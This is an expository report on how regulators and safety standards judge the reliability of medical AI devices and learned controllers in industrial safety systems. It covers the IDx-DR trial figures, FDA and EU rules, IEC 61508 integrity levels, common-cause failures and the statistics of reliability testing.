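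Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the decisive study in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff at each site operated the system after standardised training. A specialist reading centre used more extensive images to establish which patients had the disease. The preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

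The reading centre could give a diagnosis for 852 patients, and IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them.

| IDx-DR result | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and the researchers reported 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for this. Both exceed the thresholds, although the 95% interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below 85%.

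The system gave no result for the other 33 patients, about 4%. If all 33 had the disease and were counted as missed cases, sensitivity would fall to 173 out of 231, or 74.9%. If none had it and all were counted as false alarms, specificity would fall to 85.0%. Both assumptions are extreme, and a practice that gets no usable picture can refer the patient to a specialist, so the harm may be no more than an unneeded appointment. Still, missing results for 4% of patients can matter more than the sampling error a confidence interval describes.

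The table also gives the best available estimate of how likely the next patient is to have the disease. Of the 581 people with a negative result, 25 (4.3%) had it, as did 173 (73%) of the 238 with a positive result. In a practice where only 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that 1.5% of patients with a negative result and 48% of those with a positive result have it. So a doctor can tell a patient how often a negative result is wrong among people like those in the trial, but she can't tell from the trial whether that patient's result is more doubtful than another's.

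The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, only for images from one camera, the Topcon NW400. It also excluded some patients, such as those with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment of the eye. These limits keep the patients the device is used on similar to those in the trial, which makes the trial's figures more relevant to each of them.

### When a doctor can review the reasoning

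US law has one test that applies to individual recommendations, but software that passes it may not need FDA review at all. Since 2016, the law has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions, but it must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

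The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Since the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A retinal classifier is still a device because it analyses images.

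A program might recommend a drug dose from a published guideline and show the rule, the patient's kidney function and the source. A doctor can check that recommendation for the patient, and might notice that the kidney result is a month old. If the recommendation comes from a neural network that combines hundreds of values, the doctor can see the inputs but cannot retrace the calculation. The exemption relies on the doctor's check in place of testing, so it makes sense only if doctors actually check. If they are too busy, patients get recommendations that no doctor has checked, from a program whose average performance no regulator has reviewed.

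### Independence and consequences in generative AI

Generative AI produces text or other content in response to open-ended input. A chatbot that asks about chest pain and then tells the patient to go to hospital or stay at home performs the same task as a classifier, but its manufacturer cannot list all the conversations that might lead to its answer. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

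*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) grades a function on two scales. The first has four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the scales to the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, the probability and severity of harm. As a device becomes more independent, fewer people can stop an error, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

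Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should".

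The FDA is considering testing devices in a way modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests covering up to ten areas, depending on its use and risk. One area is whether it expresses suitable uncertainty and defers to a clinician. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Another area is whether the device answers repeated or reworded questions consistently. The FDA would then want confirmation in more realistic conditions, which could range from a test on past patients' data to a prospective trial. A device could also run in "shadow" mode, producing outputs that nobody uses to treat the patient.

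The test of uncertainty is the closest the FDA has come to asking whether a device can identify cases where its output is uncertain, but the result would still be a rate over many test questions. A device that expressed suitable doubt in 95% of difficult conversations would be overconfident in the other 5%, and a patient would not know which kind she was having.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects that the boundary between informing and directing is unclear, so two companies could grade similar devices differently. It fears that small differences in grade will lead to large differences in requirements, and that companies will then design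 their products around the boundaries. It also wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead of a general "competency", which could suggest that a device has human-like judgement.

The Chamber and the FDA also disagree about software for patients. Innolitics reports that the FDA may rate functions for patients as more consequential because patients cannot check the output. The Chamber replies that the rating should depend on whether a safeguard stands between the output and a clinical decision. A tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that tells her to change her medication today. But the Chamber's argument applies only where a qualified person reviews the output, and a patient using a chatbot at home may act on it before anyone has reviewed it.

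Groups representing hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is accountable for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for their products' safety and performance, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA has remarked that users may be unable to verify a complex model's recommendations, which supports the groups' position.

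Companies do not yet know how much evidence each grade would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not link its grid to particular tests or to the three existing risk classes for medical devices. Draft guidance may settle some of this, and Taylor reports that writing it is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

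### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules. Under the AI Act, passed in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs such an assessment, so most diagnostic classifiers are high-risk.

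Three articles of the Act directly concern reliability. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The Act sets no number for "appropriate", so 98% accuracy might be enough for one device and far too low for another. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

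Article 13 requires those instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy, to help users interpret the output and, where appropriate, to describe the system's performance for particular groups of people. A hospital considering the retinal classifier could therefore expect to learn of any known loss of accuracy on other scanners. As with FDA labelling, it would learn of the problem only if the provider had foreseen it.

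Article 14 comes closest to addressing individual predictions. Providers must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively, understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation. The doctor can therefore reject Patient B's result, but she needs some sign that it is doubtful, and a screen that shows 0.97 for both patients doesn't provide one.

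The AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the notified body check the new requirements within the existing medical device assessment, so manufacturers don't need a separate approval and can combine the paperwork. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Until then, manufacturers of diagnostic classifiers mainly have to satisfy the medical device rules.

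### Monitoring after release

A trial tests one version of a device on one set of patients. The FDA acknowledges that performance can change as patients, diseases, equipment or users' habits change, and that testing before release may not control these risks completely. Users may not notice such changes in performance, particularly if the process is highly automated or if one doctor sees the prediction and another sees the outcome.

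Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. In its draft guidance, the agency also encourages them to look for falling performance before it does harm, by tracking shifts in the input data, missing values and changes in how common the disease is. A monitoring plan should describe how the company will correct any problems it finds. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a 510(k) application, but it can require one as a condition of premarket approval or for a new type of device that comes through the De Novo route.

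A retrained model is no longer the one tested in the trial. A manufacturer that plans to update its model can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Regulators are still working out how to measure the performance of devices in use. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical experience with such measurement, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Accuracy can be hard to measure promptly because the correct diagnosis may not be known until later. A practice using IDx-DR rescreens patients with a negative result after a year, so a missed case may go unnoticed until then. Changes in the input data can be seen immediately, but they do not always affect accuracy.

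In its paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit from cheaper applications, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release measures performance at only one point in time and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that no earlier study could predict. The point about unpredictable failures is sound, but patients who use the device before monitoring reveals a problem bear the added risk. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

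### The case for population evidence, and its limits

Regulators have good reasons to judge devices by their results on populations. A regulator makes one decision, whether a product may be sold for a stated use, and it should rest on how many people are helped and harmed because it affects everyone who will use the product. A company can also measure a device's share of correct answers against a goal fixed in advance, and others can check the result, but nobody can do the same for the correctness of the next prediction. The FDA's paper on generative AI also compares devices with doctors, who qualify without being examined on every situation they might meet.

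The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a newly qualified doctor can say that she has never seen a scan like this one and ask a colleague. Testing a classifier's average performance does not show that it can do this, and its score may be just as high for an unfamiliar case. Population evidence is also weaker for smaller groups, and manufacturers may not report subgroup results at all, as with the recalled devices described earlier.

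Restrictions on use help ensure that a patient resembles the population in which the device was tested. A practice can check whether it has the right camera and whether the patient has had laser treatment, which would prevent the use of IDx-DR on someone in Patient B's position. Such checks could not have identified the 25 people in the trial whom the system wrongly passed as free of serious disease. They met the same entry conditions and got the same message as the 556 people it passed correctly.

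## What functional safety asks of industrial control

Engineers who make a chemical plant safe start with a possible accident, such as a reactor explosion, rather than with the accuracy of the plant's classifier. They decide how rare the accident must be, then work out how often each protective system may fail. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on those systems working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also publishes standards for particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

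### From an accident to a failure target

A team begins with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong, how often, and how much harm it would do. Suppose the team estimates that the reactor's cooling will fail once every 10 years, and that each failure would cause an explosion if nothing intervened. If the company will tolerate at most one explosion every 10,000 years, the protection may fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 cooling failures.

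According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, IEC 61508 ranks the ways to reduce risk. Engineers should first look for an inherently safe design, such as a smaller reactor that cannot get hot enough to explode. They should then consider guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Functional safety concerns the protective devices.

For the reactor, the engineers might specify that a valve must cut off the feed within five seconds of the temperature passing 180 °C. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. It needs a sensor, a small computer and a valve, and its probability of failure on demand is the chance that the trip does not work when the cooling fails. IEC 61508 uses this probability to grade safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act more than once a year, or continuously, it uses the hourly rate of dangerous failures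 instead.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so each hourly rate is a ten-thousandth of the probability beside it. The reactor trip's target of 1 in 1,000 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

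On these figures alone, a classifier that misses 2% of dangerous states would reach only SIL 1. IDx-DR, the retinal screening system, missed 12.6% of the patients with the disease in its trial, too many even for SIL 1. It can still be a good screening test, because the next yearly screening may find a patient it missed, whereas one missed cooling failure may destroy a plant. But the comparison shows how much the usual figures in the two fields differ.

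### Worn valves and wrong numbers

A SIL also depends on how engineers built the system, because IEC 61508 treats two kinds of failure differently. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out or break, and engineers can estimate their rate. Suppose a valve jams about once in 500 years and staff test it every year. A jam lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the valve will not close at any given moment is about 1 in 1,000. In general, if λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2.

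A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the design, and only a change to the design, manufacture or operating procedures can remove it. If a programmer typed 810 instead of 180 as the temperature limit, the trip would fail every time, and so would a second computer running the same program. A failure rate for such mistakes would mean little, so engineers try to prevent them. They write an exact specification, trace each part of the program back to it, test the program against it, and have independent people check the work. These requirements become stricter as the SIL rises.

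### Why a misclassification fits neither category

A learned classifier runs on ordinary hardware and software, so it can fail because of a hardware fault or a coding mistake. It can also give a wrong answer when neither is present.

When a deterministic classifier makes an error, the error looks systematic, because the same readings produce the same wrong answer every time. The usual methods for handling systematic errors need a specification, and nobody has written one for a learned classifier. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that the choice of training data takes the specification's place, so engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. In ordinary safety software, engineers can usually design the measure against each hazard so that it doesn't affect how the software handles the others. But correcting a classifier by adding training data for one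 hazard may change how it responds to another.

It is also tempting to treat the error as random, because nobody knows which case will come next. The share of dangerous states that a classifier misses does depend on chance, but the chance lies in the plant and not in the classifier. Suppose 90% of dangerous states come from lost cooling, of which the classifier misses 1%, and 10% come from contaminated feed, of which it misses 11%. Overall it misses

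0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

If the company changes supplier and contamination then causes half of the dangerous states, the miss rate rises to 6%, even with the same classifier. The mix of cases that a system handles in use is called its operational profile, and a miss rate holds only for the profile on which it was measured.

Repetition does not help much either. A reading taken one second later is almost the same as the one before, so a classifier that misses a dangerous state will probably miss it again. Reading the sensors twice is therefore unlikely to reduce a 2% miss rate to 2% of 2%. Adding a second copy of the classifier helps even less, since it will always agree with the original.

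The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes this as a new type of uncertainty, beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. It mentions that the statistics of random hardware failure could be extended to a system's operating environment, but calls this approach relatively novel. The approach also requires demonstrating the failure rate by testing, which can take a very large number of cases.

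### How the standards classify AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. To fill this gap, it grades an AI component by both its technology and its use.

The technology falls into one of three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand, or one that a program learned from data and an engineer then analysed and verified. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known. A deep neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III, although the software libraries beneath it can be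 in Class I. New methods of checking a network could move it from Class III to Class II.

The report also defines six levels of use.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A classifier that triggers the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A program that looks for faults in the trip's sensor |
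| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps write the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program on a separate computer that predicts product quality |

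At level D, engineers can use any class of AI and apply existing safety concepts, and the AI may keep learning in operation. At every other level, the AI must finish learning before use, and there is no accepted way to use Class III technology. Engineers who want a neural network to trigger the trip therefore need a convincing case that it belongs in Class II.

Binding requirements for that case are still being prepared. The third edition of IEC 61508-1, which sets the general requirements, will replace the 2010 edition. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, includes Class I software, includes Class II software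 only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes Class III software.

Under the draft, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs any class of AI, including Class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a neural network whose outputs have no SIL. According to the draft, the standard also does not give a final SIL to only part of a safety function, so even a well-supported classifier would have to be assessed together with its sensors and valves.

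TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. AI experts and functional safety experts are writing the series together, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists Part 3 as a committee draft, with comments closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers who want to put a Class II network into a safety function may therefore have a new edition of IEC 61508 before they have all the accompanying guidance.

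### The EU's rules for machines

Companies that sell machines in the European Union must also comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers robots, presses, saws and most other equipment with powered moving parts, as well as safety components sold separately. A safety component can be software, such as a program that stops a saw when a hand comes near. A program that only sorts planks would not qualify.

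Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of the six involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. Uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks is one possible ground for putting a category on the list.

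The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include networks whose parameters no longer change. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing and certification company Intertek, takes the broader view. In a longer version on the Cristal Standards site (2025), Intertek argues that a fixed network's behaviour also came from learning, which makes it less predictable than a conventional program. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would gain from a broad reading. The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading, because it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a fixed network does not evolve during its life.

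The dispute may matter less for cameras that detect people. Devices designed to detect people are on another list, and their manufacturers can avoid outside assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers a learned detector, its manufacturer needs an outside assessment under either reading.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission had published four chapters of its own guide by November 2026, but that the editors had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. Official advice on these functions may therefore come late, and it will not be legally binding.

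The regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this requirement could not be met by a classifier alone if it sometimes misses a person. But the regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Manufacturers must enable safety software to record data on its decisions, and keep the data for a year. These records can help investigators after an accident.

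In July 2026, the European Union changed how its AI Act applies to machinery, to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery, though they still will to medical devices. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Regulation has its own standards for these requirements, manufacturers can show compliance by following the AI Act's standards. But in October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) listed only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and described the rest as still under development.

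### Giving the safety function to something simpler

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the classifier out of the safety function. The usual design has five steps.

1. The learned system advises the operators or controls the process, within whatever range they allow it.
2. Engineers define the dangerous state by a simple measurement, such as a temperature above 180 °C.
3. They give the job of preventing that state to a conventional device with its own sensor, computer and valve.
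4. They make sure the device's commands override those of the learned system, which can neither switch it off nor change its limit.
5. They test the device regularly, and calculate its probability of failure on demand from its parts.

The device can take several forms. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition holds; for example, it keeps a press from closing while its guard is open. A limit keeps a command within a fixed range. If the limit for a valve is 60% open, the valve stops there even when the learned controller signals it to open fully. A fallback controller is a simpler program that takes over when the learned controller stops responding or leaves its permitted range.

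The Bureau of Indian Standards text uses "supervisor" for a system that checks or approves automated decisions. A person can also be the supervisor, but may make things worse. In the text's example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice, and a driver who doesn't know about the ice gets impatient and takes over. A temperature trip avoids the risk of human impatience, but it can respond only to temperature.

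If the trip alone meets the target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the safety case needs no claim about how often the classifier is right, but it must still cover how often the learned system creates danger. Suppose a learned controller saves energy by running the reactor close to its temperature limit, and the trip has to act 10 times a year instead of once in 10 years. With the same trip, the company should now expect one explosion every 100 years, which is 100 times the rate it was willing to tolerate.

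### When the classifier and the trip fail together

Now suppose that the classifier also helps with protection. When it recognises a dangerous state, the control system brings the reactor back to safety, and the trip has to act only when the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 2% of dangerous states and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that neither works is

0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002,

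or 2 in 100,000. But this multiplication is valid only if the trip is no more likely to fail when the classifier has missed something.

Suppose instead that both use the same temperature sensor, and that a fault in it causes a tenth of the classifier's misses. The same fault disables the trip. In 0.2% of dangerous states, therefore, neither can work. In the other 1.8%, the classifier misses for some other reason and the trip still fails once in 1,000 times. The total is

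0.002 + 0.018 × 0.001 = 0.002018,

or about 2 in 1,000. One shared sensor has made the protection 100 times worse. The combination is now only half as good as the trip would be alone with its own sensor. Buying a trip that is ten times as reliable would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the sensor. Adding a separate sensor would remove most of it.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A shared power supply can cause one, as can a technician who sets two sensors wrongly on the same day. According to IEC, the new edition of IEC 61508-2, the part on hardware, introduces requirements on common-cause failures. These failures can also occur when no equipment is broken. If a hot spot forms at the bottom of the reactor and every sensor is at the top, the classifier and the trip can both miss it.

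Under IEC 61511, engineers may not claim that an ordinary control system, not built to the safety standard, reduces a risk more than tenfold. A classifier in such a system would count as missing at least 10% of dangerous states, even if tests suggested 2%. With an independent trip, the claimed chance that both fail would be 10 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 100,000. The rule allows for some error in the classifier's test results, but it does not make it acceptable for the classifier and the trip to share a sensor.

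### Learned controllers at work

Google has used this kind of design to cool its data centres. Google DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system in which neural networks use thousands of sensor readings to choose settings for the cooling equipment every five minutes. The local control system then checks the settings against the operators' fixed limits. Operators can take back control at any time, and conventional rules then run the cooling. The company reported average energy savings of about 30%.

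In early 2022, the control system manufacturer Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller run part of a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. It operated valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

Both examples show that learned systems can control real equipment well under normal conditions, but they provide much less evidence about rare dangers. If a plant's cooling fails once in 10 years on average, a 35-day trial has about a 1% chance of including a failure. A successful trial is therefore good evidence of energy savings or product quality, but the evidence for safety has to come mainly from the conventional protection.

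Warehouse vehicles often divide the work in a similar way. Learned software may plan the route and recognise shelves, while a laser scanner built to a safety standard stops the vehicle if anything enters the area in front of it. The scanner does not need to distinguish a person from a box.

Governments recommend similar caution. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in decisions, to plan for the AI's failure, and not to let systems such as large language models make safety decisions. The advice suits a plant with a conventional trip, but it sets no failure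 rates, so it is less help to an engineer without a conventional alternative to the AI.

### When no simple rule defines the danger

A temperature limit is easy to write down, but nobody can write a formula for recognizing a person from the pixels in a camera image. The person may be crouching, carrying a ladder or half hidden behind a pallet. Engineers use machine learning for this task because they have no such formula, which is also why they cannot check the answer with a simple rule.

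Engineers can sometimes change the task. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, stops a press when anything interrupts a beam. This works because nothing should be in the opening while the press is moving. They can also put up a fence, or make a robot so slow and weak that a collision would not injure anyone.

These measures can make some machines useless. A harvester that stopped for any object ahead of it would also stop for the crop. A forklift has to drive up to pallets while keeping away from people standing beside them. If such a machine has no human driver to distinguish people from everything else, the classifier has to do so, and it then performs the safety function. This use is level A1 in TR 5469, where the requirements are hardest to meet.

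The requirement is also much harder to meet here than in the reactor example. Suppose people step into a driverless forklift's path twice an hour and its camera system misses 2% of them. It then makes 0.04 dangerous errors an hour, or one every 25 hours, while SIL 2 allows fewer than one in a million hours. A camera takes many pictures a second, so the system may miss a person in one picture but detect them in another. But pictures taken a moment apart are very similar, and the classifier may miss a person in an unusual position in all of them.

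Even perfect detection may not be enough. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a model that uses measured distances to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the company speeds up the machine, the machine needs more room to stop. The sensor readings look the same, but the distance the model classifies as safe is now too short.

Adding a different type of sensor can help. If a camera misses 2% of people and a heat sensor misses 5%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 person in 1,000. The heat sensor can detect a worker whose dark clothing hides them from the camera, but a pallet may hide a worker from both. Engineers need to know how often both sensors miss the same person for reasons like this before they can multiply the two rates.

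Some medical equipment can use the same protection as the reactor. An insulin pump with a learned controller could have a conventional circuit that enforces a fixed maximum dose, whatever the controller calculates. The retinal classifier cannot be protected this way, because no simple measurement can show that it has missed the disease.

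## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Engineers can calculate a valve's failure rate from its parts, but they have to measure a learned classifier's failure rate by testing it. The simplest test plan allows no failures. If a classifier is wrong on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent random cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 100, this chance falls to 5% after 299 cases. So an engineer who tests about 300 cases and sees no errors can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. At that confidence level, the number of error-free tests needed is about 3 divided by the claimed rate.

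The 95% describes the test, which a classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time.

A single failure makes the test much longer. The engineer then has to include the chance of exactly one error, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Claimed failure rate (95% confidence) | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
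|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The engineer has to choose a test plan beforehand. Someone who plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,700 gives a bad classifier two chances to pass. A classifier that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

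A classifier that meets the claimed limit can still fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of classifying 3,000 cases without an error. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is still only 74%.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count toward the test. To show that a retinal classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 patients with a disease, a hospital needs 300 patients who have it, which means testing about 3,000 patients if 10% have the disease. The reactor's protection may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 cooling failures, so a classifier that did this job would have to be tested on 3,000 cooling failures. The plant has one cooling failure every 10 years and would take 30,000 years to produce that many, so the engineers would have to simulate nearly all of them.

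### Four conditions

The test cases must come from the operational profile, the mix of cases met in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that nobody could convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. If the engineers simulate 3,000 dangerous states that all involve lost cooling, they learn nothing about the failure rate when the feed is contaminated. If the classifier may decline difficult cases, the claim covers only the cases it accepts.

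The labels must be correct. If 1 label in 500 is wrong, even a perfect classifier will seem to make about six errors in 3,000 tests. Labels that hide real errors are more dangerous. If the experts who label the scans overlook the same faint signs as the classifier, they will record its misses as correct answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt may then be whether the simulation and the means of checking each answer can be trusted.

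The test cases must also be independent. Suppose 3,000 camera images come from 30 scenes, and the classifier gets either every image in a scene right or every image wrong. The engineer then has only 30 independent tests, which support a failure rate of about 1 in 10. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

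*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when someone doubts that the tests are independent, a growing run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a claim under the most cautious assumptions. The reason is that if failures come in long bursts, a system that is not quite good enough can also run for a very long time without one.

Finally, the model must stay the same. An engineer who retrains a classifier after 3,000 successful tests has a new, untested classifier. It may well be better, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The engineer would have to run the software for a long time without seeing a new fault to be confident that the fix had not introduced one.

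### Very low failure rates

Some failure rates are too low to test in any practical time. In the earlier example, people step into a driverless forklift's path twice an hour, and SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous error in a million hours. The classifier may therefore miss at most 1 person in 2 million. Demonstrating this takes 6 million encounters without a miss. One forklift working day and night would need about 340 years, and a fleet of 100 would need more than three years.

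Aircraft software has stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail on at most one in a billion 10-hour flights. If the system processes 10 inputs a second, it handles 360,000 on each flight, so it must fail on fewer than 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

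Testing can still take impractically long if engineers correct faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

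The argument is weaker for a system that decides rarely. If a system processes one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. A retinal classifier can process scans much faster than patients arrive, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. But somebody still has to find as many different patients as there are test inputs and diagnose each one.

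Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering what an observer should believe after a test. Someone who starts with no useful knowledge about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that person would need to have already seen a billion.

Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but nearly all the final confidence may then have to come from that knowledge. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

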